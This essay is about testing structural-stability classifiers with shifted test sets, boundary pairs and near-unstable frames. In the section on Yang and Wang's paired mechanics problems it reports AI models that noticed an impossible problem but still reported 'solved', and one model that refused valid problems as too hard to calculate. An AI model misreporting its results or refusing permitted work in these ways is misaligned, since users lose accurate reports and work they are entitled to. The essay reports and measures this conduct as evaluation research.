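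A shift can also change how the drawings look, for example if an office marks hinges in black instead of red. It can sometimes change the correct label too, for example if crossing bars are connected in the training drawings but not in the office's.

Sound training data may still not determine how the network treats new cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Such models may differ widely on other data. The researchers contrast this with training data that contain a misleading clue. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink improved its score, so retraining on the same pictures would tend to produce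 the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, can produce a model with different faults. D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

The three networks of Zhang, Tian and Zhang also scored equally on the original test and unequally on new structures, but they differed in both design and starting parameters. A developer can isolate the effect of the seed by training ten copies of one design with different seeds and testing them on the same new structures. If all ten misclassify the same frames, the training data probably lack something those frames require. If they misclassify different frames, several solutions fit the training data, and the score of any one copy depends partly on chance.

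### Changing one thing at a time

A test set from a new source usually differs from the training data in several ways at once, so a low score doesn't show which difference caused the errors. Test sets that each change only one feature make the cause easier to identify.

| What changes | What stays the same | How to make the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (which joints the bars connect) | Numbers of joints and bars, drawing style | Generate new patterns of connection and label them with the rank test |
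| Size | Type of truss, pixels per panel | Repeat the same panel more often |
| Joint type | Positions of the bars | Exchange hinges and rigid joints, then recalculate the label |
| Drawing style | The structures | Redraw them with other line widths and hinge symbols, or print and scan them |
| Origin | Type and size, as far as possible | Use frames from a textbook or another office |

*Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation* (2026) describes a network that predicts stress, trained on 11 shapes with 20 loads each. One test used new loads on the same shapes, and another used seven new shapes, including a triangle, a hexagon and a figure of eight. If the network did badly only on the new shapes, the developer would know to add shapes to the training data, not loads.

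Testing on longer trusses can change the drawing scale as well as the number of panels. An eight-panel truss drawn across a 256-pixel image has 32 pixels per panel, half as many as a four-panel truss of the same width. A network that fails on the longer truss may do so because of the extra panels or because the hinges are smaller. Drawing the four-panel truss at half size also gives it 32 pixels per panel, so comparing results on the two trusses isolates the effect of the number of panels.

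The topology set should include mechanisms with exactly 2j − 3 bars, such as the pair of squares with both diagonals in the left square. Otherwise a network could score well just by counting bars. Making hinges rigid tends to turn mechanisms into stable structures, so the tester has to make sure the joint-type set still contains enough mechanisms.

Some kinds of structure are also harder to classify than others, even for a network trained on them. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the developer can train a second network on the new kind of structure and test both networks on the same cases. If the original scores 80% and the second scores 95%, unfamiliarity accounts for up to 15 percentage points of the original's error. If both score 80%, more varied training data may not help much.

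Testing one feature at a time can miss failures that occur only when two features change together. A network might correctly classify scanned drawings of small trusses and clean drawings of large ones but fail on scanned drawings of large trusses, so the tester should add some cases with two changes. Each test set also needs enough structures of its own. Ruling out a false-stable rate of 1% takes 299 unstable structures, all classified correctly, so testing all five features separately takes 1,495.

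### Lattices and particle networks

Head studied how the size and origin of spring networks affect graph neural networks that classify them as rigid or non-rigid. One population consisted of triangular lattices L nodes wide and L nodes high. Head removed springs at random until between 60% and 70% remained, then calculated whether each lattice resisted a slow shearing motion. About 53% of the lattices were non-rigid. Models trained and tested on lattices of one size were about 93% accurate for L = 20 and 97% for L = 100.

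The other population came from simulations of gels. Particles drifted in a box, and whenever two overlapped, the program joined them permanently with a spring. It later sheared the network and labelled it rigid if its stiffness exceeded a threshold. Accuracy on these networks stayed below 90%. The models had also trained on particle networks, so this result shows that particle networks are harder to classify than lattices, but not how well a model trained on lattices would classify them.

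Maxwell's count helps to explain the difference. In a complete triangular lattice each node has six springs, and two nodes share each spring, so j nodes have 3j springs. If a fraction p remains, the count for a large lattice is approximately

3pj = 2j, so p = 2/3.

The actual threshold for very large lattices is about 0.66. Random removal thins a large lattice almost evenly, so the total number of springs largely determines whether it is rigid. But particles form clumps, and a clump may have redundant springs while the rest of the network has too few. The pair of squares with both diagonals in the left square has the same defect on a small scale.

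Head generated lattices of L = 100 with increasing amounts of this kind of clustering, which physicists call spatial correlation, to test whether it lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 80% as the correlation increased. Head appears to have trained as well as tested on the correlated lattices, so this result too is mainly evidence about how hard the lattices are to classify. Giving the models the positions of the nodes and the lengths of the springs did not measurably change accuracy on either population.

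Collecting more examples might improve accuracy on the largest particle networks. Head had only 780 networks of 10,000 particles, and accuracy on them was still rising as the training set grew. Accuracy had almost levelled off for networks of 100 and 1,000 particles.

Head also tested every model on networks of other sizes. The results for lattices were:

| Trained on | Tested on L = 20 | Tested on L = 50 | Tested on L = 100 |
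|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20 | 92.6% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| L = 50 | 89% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| L = 100 | 86% | 94.0% | 97.2% |

Large lattices are easier to classify, probably because fewer of them are near the boundary between stable and unstable. This would explain why all three models score about the same in the last column, and why the model in the first row seems to improve on lattices less like its training data. Comparing models within a column is fairer because the test lattices are the same. By that comparison, training on small lattices did not reduce accuracy on large ones, which could save a developer a lot of time because small lattices are quicker to simulate. On lattices of L = 20, the model trained at L = 100 scored between six and seven points lower than the model trained at L = 20.

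Models transferred less well between sizes of particle network than between sizes of lattice, so a developer who had tested only lattices could have concluded that size hardly matters. On networks of 100 particles, the model trained on that size was 87.0% accurate, compared with 72% for the model trained on 1,000 particles and 75.4% for the one trained on 10,000. Head estimates that, across the particle tests, a tenfold difference in size lowered accuracy by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and recommends training models for a range of sizes and using the one closest in size to the network being classified.

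### A search that finds the classifier's errors

Head then used a lattice model to search for a load-bearing backbone, a minimal set of springs that keeps the lattice rigid. The search started from a complete lattice of L = 20, picked springs at random, and removed each one if the model still classified the lattice as rigid without it. It stopped when no more springs could be removed under this rule. The search left small, disconnected fragments, which cannot carry a load from one side of the lattice to the other. A correct result would have been one rigid cluster spanning the lattice.

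The model had been 92.6% accurate on random lattices of the same size. Head concludes that a model trained on uncorrelated lattices cannot be applied to correlated ones. Removing springs according to a rule creates correlations, but the search also changed the proportion of springs present. The training lattices had 60% to 70% of their springs, while the search started at 100% and may have ended well below 60%. Testing the model on randomly thinned lattices across that wider range would show how much of the failure came from the number of springs alone.

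The fragments also imply that the model had learned to use more than the number of springs. A program that only counted springs would have stopped the search when about 66% remained. Randomly thinned triangular lattices stay connected well below that level, and Head looked between 20% and 40% for the point at which they become disconnected. Because a graph network bases each node's value on the connections around it, a small, dense fragment could produce values much like those from part of a rigid lattice, even with a gap all around it. That would explain the result, although the experiment does not prove it.

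A search of this kind would be risky even if the model were much better. Removing a spring can never make a non-rigid network rigid, so after the first wrong removal, every later "rigid" classification is also an error, and the search acts on all of them. It stops only when the model correctly classifies the result of every remaining removal as non-rigid.

Suppose the search has reached a rigid lattice of 500 springs, all of them necessary for rigidity. The model must now output "non-rigid" 500 times in a row. If its errors are independent and its false-stable rate is e, it does so with probability (1 − e)^500.

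| False-stable rate | Chance that the search stops correctly |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

Errors on such similar lattices are unlikely to be independent, so the true chances could be higher or lower. These lattices are also unusually difficult to classify, since each is only one spring short of being rigid. The false-stable rate for them may be far higher than the rate measured on random lattices.

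Design programs that rank finished candidates have a related problem. Suppose a program generates 10,000 frames, half of them unstable, and the classifier passes 1% of the unstable frames as stable and rejects no stable ones. It accepts 5,000 stable frames and 50 mechanisms, so about 1% of the accepted frames are unstable. If the program then picks the ten lightest, the unstable share may be much higher, because leaving out a necessary bar makes a frame lighter. In the worst case, all ten are mechanisms. In a milder form of this problem, the network in the metamaterial search described earlier overestimated the number of free motions in the extreme designs that the search favoured.

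Design searches are an obvious use for fast models. *Predicting and designing the rheology of disordered networks with geometric deep learning* describes using graph networks to predict how polymer networks deform and, in reverse, to design polymer networks. If a stability classifier is used this way, its test set should include the designs that the search selects, labelled by exact calculation. A random sample of all the candidates considered would not show how selection affects the classifier's accuracy.

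Exact calculation can also guide the search. *Blind directions of physical learning networks* (2026) describes small spring networks made by removing springs one at a time from a slightly irregular triangular lattice. The program kept a removal only if the network stayed rigid, with exactly three free motions, those of the network as a whole. It continued until nodes had an average of four springs, the minimum that Maxwell's count allows for a rigid network. The 27 networks came from nine original geometries, with three versions of each, so a test set made from them would have nine independent groups.

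The reason to use a model instead of an exact method is speed. On lattices of L = 100, Head's model was about 320 times faster than the pebble game, an exact method that applies a counting rule like Laman's to plane networks. The model took 2.5 milliseconds and the pebble game took 0.81 seconds. For the related question of whether a cluster of springs extends across the whole system, the exact method was slightly faster, taking 1.31 milliseconds against the model's 1.87.

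The model's faster answers saved little time in the backbone search. A complete lattice of L = 20 has 1,200 springs, and an exact search has to check each one only once, because a spring that is necessary now stays necessary as others are removed. Even at 0.81 seconds per check, the time for a lattice with 25 times as many nodes, the exact search would take 16 minutes. The model could finish in three seconds, but its result would be wrong.

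### When "unseen" means the same catalogue

*Predicting deformation mechanisms in architected metamaterials using GNN* (Indurkar, Karlapati and colleagues, 2022) classifies three-dimensional lattices by how they deform. The bars of some lattices mainly stretch or shorten, which makes the material stiff for its weight, while the bars of others mainly bend. A bending lattice would usually be a mechanism if its joints were hinges, so the distinction is closely related to kinematic stability.

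The labels come from how a lattice's stiffness depends on its density. The stiffness E is proportional to ρ^n, where ρ is the fraction of the lattice's volume that is solid. Halving ρ halves the stiffness when n = 1, which indicates stretching, and quarters it when n = 2, which indicates bending. Indurkar and colleagues labelled lattices with n below 1.05 as stretching, those with n above 1.95 as bending, and the rest as combined.

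The researchers randomly divided 17,201 lattices from a public catalogue, using 90% for training and 10% for validation. The network was 95.2% accurate on the training lattices and 81.8% accurate on the validation lattices. When they merged the bending and combined classes, accuracy rose to 98.85% on the training lattices and 92.27% on the validation lattices, or about 133 errors in 1,721 validation lattices.

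Indurkar and colleagues' test does not support their conclusion that the network "generalises very well for any lattice structure" in detecting stretching. The validation lattices were new to the network but came from the same catalogue as the training lattices. Even these appear to have been noticeably harder for the network, given the 13-point gap between training and validation in the three-class task. The researchers also suggest using the network on lattices with missing bars or misplaced joints, but they report no test on such lattices.

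The researchers could use the catalogue for stricter tests. It covers six families of crystal symmetry, from cubic to monoclinic, so they could leave one family at a time out of training and test the network on it. They could also remove bars from the validation lattices and recalculate the labels. The bars of a lattice usually stretch when many meet at each joint and bend when few do, but the researchers found exceptions of both kinds. Reporting accuracy on these exceptions alone would show whether the network does better than a rule based on the average number of bars per joint.

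Other engineering studies have the same gap. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of models that use physical knowledge to detect faults or predict wear. It found that most of the evidence for generalisation came from conditions within the range of the training data, and that performance on truly new conditions, environments or machines was "almost never targeted directly". These studies mainly concern batteries and bearings, so the finding is only indirect evidence about structural engineering. In that field, *GNN for Structural Displacement Prediction* (2026) reports that a graph network predicts the movements of building frames well, but the paper leaves frames with more joints and members to future work.

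Braun and colleagues also warn about adding simulated cases to the training data, a common way of improving generalisation. The model may then do better under the new conditions because it has been trained on them. Adding generated frames with rigid joints is a sensible way to prepare a stability classifier for such frames, but the developer then needs another type of structure, absent from the training data, to test how well the classifier generalises.

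### Damaged buildings in new disasters

Researchers who map damaged buildings from satellite images test their models on disasters outside the training data, because the models will be used on future disasters. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage competition. Each model received an optical image from before a disaster and a radar image from after it, and had to outline every building and classify it as intact, damaged or destroyed. In the first stage, the organisers scored the entries on held-out images from the 14 disasters in the training data. In the second, they used images from a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, neither of which was in the training data.

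The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It depends on finding and outlining buildings as well as classifying them, so it is not comparable with a classifier's accuracy.

| Entry | Familiar disasters | New disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the first stage | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Organisers' baseline model | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Winner of the second stage | Not the leader | 0.182 |

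Every team that ranked in both stages scored lower on the new disasters, and the top teams from the first stage lost 70% to 86% of their scores. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35.

Some of the loss could have come from teams tuning their models to the first test, since they could submit up to 20 entries a day. But the organisers' baseline, a standard model with default settings, lost 89% of its score, so tuning is unlikely to be the main cause. The new disasters also differed from the old ones in several ways. Fire had destroyed most of the affected buildings in California, while most of the buildings in the Jamaican images were damaged but standing. The images' pixel values also differed from those of the training images. The competition measured only the combined effect of these differences.

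The two best entries scored nearly nine times as high as the baseline on the new disasters, so some of what they had learned carried over. The winning team also adapted its model to the new images, partly by training it on the model's own provisional labels for them. Its score therefore shows what a team can achieve after receiving unlabelled images of a disaster. This is a realistic condition for rescue work, but an easier one than using a fixed model.

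*Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) also reports large drops on unfamiliar datasets, and shows that changes to a model can partly reverse them. After training on xBD, a large collection of images from many disasters, the basic model scored 29.56% overall on floods in Pakistan. A version with a different loss function and other modifications scored 56.60%. The improvements were smaller on images of an earthquake in Turkey. Models trained only on the Pakistani floods generalised less well than those trained on xBD, which the study attributes to the narrower range of the flood data.

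A little data from a new population can greatly improve a network's predictions for it. *A Foundation Model for Material Fracture Prediction* (2025) describes a model trained on steel, aluminium, shale and two other materials. Without further training, it predicted only the rough pattern of failure in concrete, but a relatively small number of concrete examples was enough to adapt it. Zhang and Liang conclude that adapting models to new structures has significantly improved generalisation in vibration monitoring. The methods they review reduce the differences between old and new data, often without labels for the new structure. An office could adapt a stability classifier to its own drawings in the same way, but would then have to test the adapted network again.

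Datasets with different names are not always independent. *StructDamage* (2026), a collection of damage photographs merged from other datasets, warns that supposedly separate sets may share sources. Textbook frames could cause the same problem for a stability classifier, because authors often reuse well-known examples. The search for near-duplicates therefore also has to cover the new set.

### What one more test set can settle

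A failure on a suitable new test set is enough to refute a general claim. If a classifier misses 30 of 100 correctly labelled mechanisms in scanned drawings, it can't be said to work on scans of that kind, whatever it scores elsewhere. Its false-stable rate on those scans is estimated at about 30%. The tester can't tell whether the scanning, the age of the drawings or the type of structure caused the errors unless only one of these was changed.

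A pass only puts an upper limit on the error rate for the population that the test set represents, and the classifier may have reached its score for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that score about equally on familiar data but differ on unfamiliar data. It warns that any one of them may do well on a particular unfamiliar set by accident. A high score on one new set therefore does not guarantee reliability on another, and a high score on familiar data is not a dependable way to choose between such models.

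Showing that a classifier works on structures from new sources requires testing enough sources as well as enough structures. Suppose a company wants to sell its classifier to any engineering office, and the classifier passes a large test at each of s offices chosen at random. The formula for an error-free test, applied to offices instead of structures, gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/s), at 95% confidence, on the share of offices where the classifier would fail.

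| Offices tested, all passed | Upper limit on the share of offices where it would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even 10,000 drawings from one office provide almost no evidence about other offices. The satellite competition has the same limitation. Its two new disasters contained 13,384 buildings, which is plenty for comparing models on those disasters, but two disasters are a small sample.

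Esteghamati and colleagues cite researchers who argue that no external test can be sufficient and that users should validate a model repeatedly where they use it. An office that wants the classifier only for its own work can do this more easily, because it doesn't have to establish how the classifier performs elsewhere. It would learn more from a random sample of its own archive than from a larger collection from other offices, provided the sample contains enough mechanisms and is labelled by exact calculation. The archive should include early drafts, since engineers will have removed most of the mechanisms from the final drawings.

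## Testing pairs of structures that differ in one detail

Few frames in an office's archive have a near-identical partner in the opposite class, so a random sample rarely shows whether a classifier responds to the detail that determines stability. A tester can build such pairs, each consisting of a stable frame and a mechanism that differ in only one detail. A classifier that gets both right has either responded to that detail or guessed correctly.

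### Why resemblance is a poor guide

Changing one detail can make a stable structure unstable, whereas in most picture-sorting tasks similar pictures have the same label. *Injective and non-injective realizations with symmetry* (2008), a mathematical study of frameworks, gives the extreme case, in which removing any bar from a stable framework with no redundant bars makes it fail the rank test. Each bar supplies one independent row of the matrix, so removing it lowers the rank by one and a motion appears. Turning a rigid joint into a hinge can also make a stable structure unstable.

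Adding a hinge can turn a stable frame into a mechanism while barely changing the picture. If the hinge symbol is nine pixels across, it alters about 64 of the 65,536 pixels in an image of the size that Zhang, Tian and Zhang used. Shifting the whole drawing by 10 pixels alters far more pixels without changing the label. An image of a stable frame can therefore differ in fewer pixels from an image of a mechanism than from a shifted copy of itself.

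The program that copies the label of the most similar training picture will usually give the same label to two frames that differ by one small circle, because it finds the same training picture for both. If only one of the frames is stable, that label is wrong for the other, so the program scores 50% on the pair, even if it scored nearly 100% on a shuffled test.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, found a similar weakness in ten datasets for language models. Systematic gaps in the data let simple rules score well, so the researchers made small edits to test cases, usually ones that changed the correct answer. One dataset asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For a picture of two chow dogs face to face, changing "two" to "three" in the sentence makes a true statement false. Scores on the edited cases were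 up to 25% lower than on the originals. These edits differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer without changing the correct one.

### Making and scoring boundary pairs

A boundary pair is two nearly identical structures of which one is stable and the other is not. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing label-changing edits by hand, because a program that made them reliably would usually need to be able to do the task already. For plane frames such a program exists, since the rank test gives the label of any edited version. A tester can proceed as follows:

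1. Take a frame from the locked test set, or generate a new one, as a list of joints and bars.
2. Make one edit: remove a bar, move a bar, exchange a hinge and a rigid joint, or disconnect two bars where they cross.
3. Run the rank test on both versions. If the labels differ, keep them as a boundary pair. If they agree, keep some as controls.
4. Draw both versions with the same program, at the same size, angle and position.
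5. Count the pair as right only if the classifier labels both versions correctly.

*One brick at a time* (2012), a survey of rigidity theory, explains that a framework with joints in general positions is rigid exactly when it has no infinitesimal mechanism. Exceptions, such as the flattened triangle, occur when the joints are in special positions. The tester can avoid accidental exceptions by shifting the joints slightly at random before step 2, as Head did with lattices, and then add deliberate ones as a separate group.

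Pairs made only by removing bars would be too easy, because the mechanism always has one bar fewer than its partner and a network that only counted bars could score well. Controls in which the frame loses a bar but stays stable help to expose this. For example, the two-panel frame with both diagonals in the left square and one in the right is stable and has 10 bars, one more than it needs. Removing any of the six bars of the left square, including the upright it shares with the right one, leaves the frame stable. Removing any of the other four creates a mechanism. All ten edited frames have nine bars, so counting bars can't distinguish the stable ones from the mechanisms.

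Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right gives no credit for always giving the same answer. A program that always answers "stable" classifies half the frames in a set of boundary pairs correctly but gets none of the pairs right, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. The pair score can't be calculated from the accuracies on stable and unstable frames alone. If a network is right about 75% of the stable versions and 75% of the unstable ones, its pair score can be anything from 50% to 75%, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pairs.

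The tester should still report false-stable errors separately, because a pair may fail only because the classifier called the stable structure unstable. The false-stable rate is probably higher on boundary pairs than on ordinary designs, because most mechanisms in an office's designs are easier to recognise. The rate on boundary pairs is more relevant when the classifier checks designs that engineers have already reviewed, because many of the mechanisms they miss may be otherwise sound designs with one wrong detail.

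Gardner and colleagues caution that this kind of test can reveal a failure but cannot confirm success, because nobody can label every case near a given one. The objection is weaker for a small frame, because a program can generate and label every version that differs by one bar, then test the classifier on each. This still doesn't test combinations of two or more edits, or frames that the tester did not start from.

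### Moving one diagonal

The two-panel frame gives a pair of structures with nine bars each. The frame is stable with one diagonal in each square, but it is a mechanism with both diagonals in the left square. A classifier can label each structure stable or unstable, so it can respond to the pair in four ways.

| Answer for one diagonal in each square | Answer for both diagonals in the left square | Result |
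|---|---|---|
| Stable | Unstable | Pair right |
| Stable | Stable | False-stable error |
| Unstable | Unstable | False alarm |
| Unstable | Stable | Both errors |

In this pair, only the mechanism has crossed diagonals, so a network could pass by treating them as a sign of instability. A larger grid with at most one diagonal per square avoids this problem. For example, a three-by-three block of hinged squares has 16 joints and 24 bars, so Maxwell's rule requires five diagonals, which can each go in a different square.

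Ethan Bolker and Henry Crapo published a simple test for such grids in 1977. Each diagonal links the row and column of its square, and the grid is stable if these links connect all the rows and columns together. There are 126 ways to place five diagonals in nine squares. By this test, 81 are stable and 45 are mechanisms, although all have the same numbers of joints and bars.

Some of the mechanisms are easy to spot because a row or column has no diagonal. In nine others, every row and column has a diagonal, but the grid still moves. In one of these, four diagonals fill the upper-left two-by-two block and the fifth is in the lower-right corner. The four diagonals link the first two rows with the first two columns, and the fifth links the third row with the third column, but nothing connects the two groups. Moving any of the four block diagonals to any empty square makes the grid stable.

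These arrangements include 1,260 pairs that differ only in the position of one diagonal. The label changes in 576 pairs, which are the boundary pairs, and the other 684 can serve as controls. Replacing a diagonal with the other diagonal of the same square gives more controls, because it never changes the label. But all these frames belong to one family, so the 576 boundary pairs are much less informative than 576 pairs from unrelated frames would be. The 299 error-free pairs needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would have to come from independent starting frames.

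A developer could also train the network on boundary pairs, which would probably improve it. The test should then include at least one kind of edit that the training pairs lack, such as exchanging hinges and rigid joints.

### Metamaterials that a single block can lock

van Mastrigt and colleagues studied the same difficulty in their metamaterials, where turning one building block can create or destroy a free motion. In the simplest of their three tasks, a design either deforms freely or locks completely. The network classified all 4,915 test designs correctly, but only 19 of them could deform. At 95% confidence, 19 correct answers are compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%. The researchers themselves considered this task too small to show whether a network had learned the boundary between the classes.

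On the task with the rare motions, the network was 99.98% accurate, with 685 correct detections and 29 false alarms. All 29 of the designs that caused false alarms appeared to be close to designs that do have such a motion, which suggests that the remaining mistakes cluster at the boundary between designs with and without one.

A random test set is poorly suited to finding such mistakes. A design that only just lacks the motion has to resemble one of the rare designs that have it, so van Mastrigt and colleagues expected random sampling to find few of these near misses. The training data also contained few, and the researchers removed more of them when they balanced the classes by discarding most of the designs without the motion. A network could therefore learn a coarse boundary that wrongly counts many near misses as having the motion, and lose very little accuracy.

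To examine the boundary, they started from designs that have the motion and turned one randomly chosen block at a time, repeating the walk 1,000 times. At each step they compared the true class with the network's answer. They described the chance that a design has the motion after s steps by

α^s + β(1 − α^(s−1)),

where α is the chance that one change leaves the motion intact and β is the share of all designs that have it. A coarse boundary would make the network's α too high, because the network would go on reporting a motion that a change had already blocked.

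The true α was 0.612, and the networks' average was 0.632. The true value agrees with a simple count, since the motion usually occupies a strip two blocks wide and changes to the other three-fifths of the design do not affect it. In a second task, whose rules the researchers could not work out, the true α was 0.846 and the networks' average was 0.851. Van Mastrigt and colleagues conclude that their networks had learned the underlying rules instead of merely interpolating between examples.

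The walk also gives an idea of how much of the test set lay at the boundary. Each design has 75 one-block variants, because each of its 25 blocks can take three other orientations. If a design has the motion, about 29 of its variants lack it. The test set had 218 designs without the motion for every one with it, so at most about 13% of those without it were one block away from having it. Ordinary accuracy therefore depended mainly on designs further from the boundary.

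This evidence is favourable but concerns only averages. A network that missed some real motions and wrongly reported an equal number of blocked ones as real would still match the true α exactly. Scoring the designs before and after each class-changing step as a pair would prevent such errors from cancelling. The conditions were also more favourable than those of Zhang and colleagues, who had 24 structures and ordinary line drawings. The network for the rare motions trained on 793,200 designs of a single size, and the researchers drew each design so that blocks able to move together had their black pixels side by side.

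In the experiment with smaller networks, the researchers varied the number of units in one layer and measured both the share of designs that the network assigned to the rare class and its α. As the layer grew, the share approached its true value first, and α kept improving after that. Test performance had almost levelled off before the network followed the boundary closely. A developer who picks the smallest network that reaches the best test score may therefore get one with a coarse boundary, which testing on boundary pairs would reveal.

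The networks did worse on larger designs. For patterns of 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 blocks, even the largest networks overestimated α, and at 7 by 7 false positives could outnumber correct detections. Van Mastrigt and colleagues attribute these errors to too few training examples, and found that more examples improved the test results at 7 by 7.

### Valid and impossible versions of a mechanics problem

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, applied paired testing to general-purpose language models. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version was valid and the other had one changed value or assumption that made it impossible, such as a load greater than the one at which the beam collapses. Two independent solvers had to agree on every answer to one part in a million, and they confirmed that each flawed version was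 impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

Models that were better at solving problems were not reliably better at rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30 impossible problems while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Three models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected all 30. The table gives results on the pairs for five of the models.

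| Model | Valid versions solved, of 30 | Impossible versions rejected, of 30 | Both right, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last row shows why the valid version matters. The model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems, which looks better than Opus 4.8's result, but it also rejected 14 valid ones. Each time it gave the difficulty of calculating by hand as its reason.

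Models sometimes reported the wrong status even though they had noticed the flaw. Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. In all 12 replies the model mentioned the flaw, and in 11 it then answered a corrected problem and reported "solved". Eight of these concerned a beam on a bed that can push but not pull. The loads would lift one end of the beam, but the problem gave a gauge reading that showed the end moving down. The models calculated the lift without using the reading. A program that read only the status would miss this discrepancy, which an engineer would see in the full reply. AI raters, not human experts, sorted these replies, although numerical checks supported their sorting.

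The results also varied with time and format. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, it rejected all 30. The new format made other models worse at solving valid versions. Opus 4.8 rejected 30 impossible problems instead of 9, but solved 19 valid versions instead of 24. Its pair score, the number of pairs with both answers right, still rose from 8 to 19. Changing the cut-off of a stability classifier can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other, and the pair score shows whether the change was worthwhile.

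Scoring models on only one half of a pair can make different models look alike. In the truss study by Apostolakis and colleagues, all thirteen models detected between 90.4% and 100% of the errors planted in students' work. But when a student insisted that correct work was wrong, the models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of the correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The two tests differed in more than whether the work was correct, because the question about correct work was also much more insistent. The researchers did not ask a neutral question about correct work, so they could not measure the effect of the wording separately.

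Neither study establishes how well language models recognise mechanisms. Yang and Wang's 30 pairs concern loads, contact and yielding, and the models received them as text without drawings. An easier set of 20 pairs included mechanisms as one of five kinds of flaw, and the best model rejected 18 of the 20. Yang and Wang also kept every problem at least 5% away from the point where its category would change, so the correct answers are secure, but the models were not tested closer to that point.

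### Stable structures with almost no stiffness

Some structures are so close to instability that the label "stable" is correct but nearly useless. The standard example is a shallow arch of two straight bars, hinged to each other at the top and to fixed supports at their feet. Holmes (2018), in *Elasticity and Stability of Shape Changing Structures*, explains that an arch owes its rigidity to its shape. An almost flat arch has little of that rigidity.

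Let the top be a height h above the supports, and let each bar have length L and stiffness k along its axis. If the top moves down by a small distance w, each bar shortens by about wh/L and pushes back with a force kwh/L. Only the fraction h/L of that force acts vertically. With two bars, the vertical stiffness is

K = 2k(h/L)².

Reducing the rise to a tenth reduces the stiffness to about a hundredth, but the rank test gives "stable" for every rise above zero.

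*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) uses an unsymmetrical timber arch of this type with a span of 10 metres and bars 28 centimetres square. The table gives calculated values for a symmetrical arch with the same span, timber and bars.

| Rise | Vertical stiffness at the top | Load at which the arch snaps through | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
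| 1 m | 14,200 N/mm | 2,800 kN | Stable |
| 10 cm | 150 N/mm | 2.9 kN | Stable |
| 1 cm | 1.5 N/mm | 0.003 kN | Stable |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Mechanism |

The arch snaps through when its top suddenly drops below the supports, turning it inside out. The load that causes this falls with the cube of the rise. The calculation assumes that the bars stay straight, but at a rise of 1 metre they would buckle first, at about a third of the load shown. At 10 centimetres, the bars' own weight puts about 3.1 kN on the top joint. This is slightly more than the arch can carry, so by this calculation the "stable" structure would snap through with no added load.

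A drawing may not show the difference. If the arch fills an image 256 pixels wide, a rise of 10 centimetres is less than three pixels and a rise of 1 centimetre is a quarter of a pixel. No classifier could tell the last two rows of the table apart from such an image.

Computer rounding also makes exact labels hard to assign here. *Almost-rigidity of frameworks* (2019) describes a three-dimensional framework with 9 joints and 21 equal bars, which satisfies the count. With perfect lengths, it has an infinitesimal mechanism in which its two halves twist against each other. With rounded coordinates, the smallest singular value of its matrix was 1.62 × 10⁻⁹. This value measures how much the bars must stretch in the easiest motion of unit size, excluding movements of the whole framework, and it is zero for a mechanism. The rounded framework is therefore stable, strictly speaking, but a program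 would classify it as a mechanism if it treated values below 10⁻⁸ as zero, though not if the limit were 10⁻¹⁰.

The tester should therefore fix this limit before generating labels and record the smallest singular value with each label. For the arch, this value is √2 h/L and the vertical stiffness is k times its square, so the value indicates how close a frame is to becoming a mechanism. The main set of boundary pairs can then exclude stable frames with very small values, as Yang and Wang excluded problems near a change of category. A second set should contain only the excluded frames.

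How to label the second set depends on what the network will be used for. An office that approves structures could reasonably label any frame below a minimum stiffness as unstable, or add a third class for frames that need a stiffness calculation. The output of a network trained on two classes cannot replace that calculation. The loss function that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, rewards an answer close to "certainly stable" equally for an arch with a rise of 1 metre and one with a rise of 10 centimetres.

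### Heatmaps and edits

A heatmap of the regions that influenced a network's answer might show whether the network used the right detail, without testing pairs. Zhang and colleagues made such a heatmap from the last filtering layer, whose output is a grid of 8 by 8 cells with 16 channels. They weighted each channel by its effect on the answer and laid the result over the drawing. They concluded that the highlighted quadrilateral had led the network to answer "unstable".

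That conclusion goes further than the heatmap supports. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, much larger than a hinge, so the map can't show whether the network used the hinges, the bars or the empty space between them. Even a sharp map would show only which parts of the image the network used. A network that responds to any four-sided outline and one that detects whether the outline has a diagonal could produce the same bright patch.

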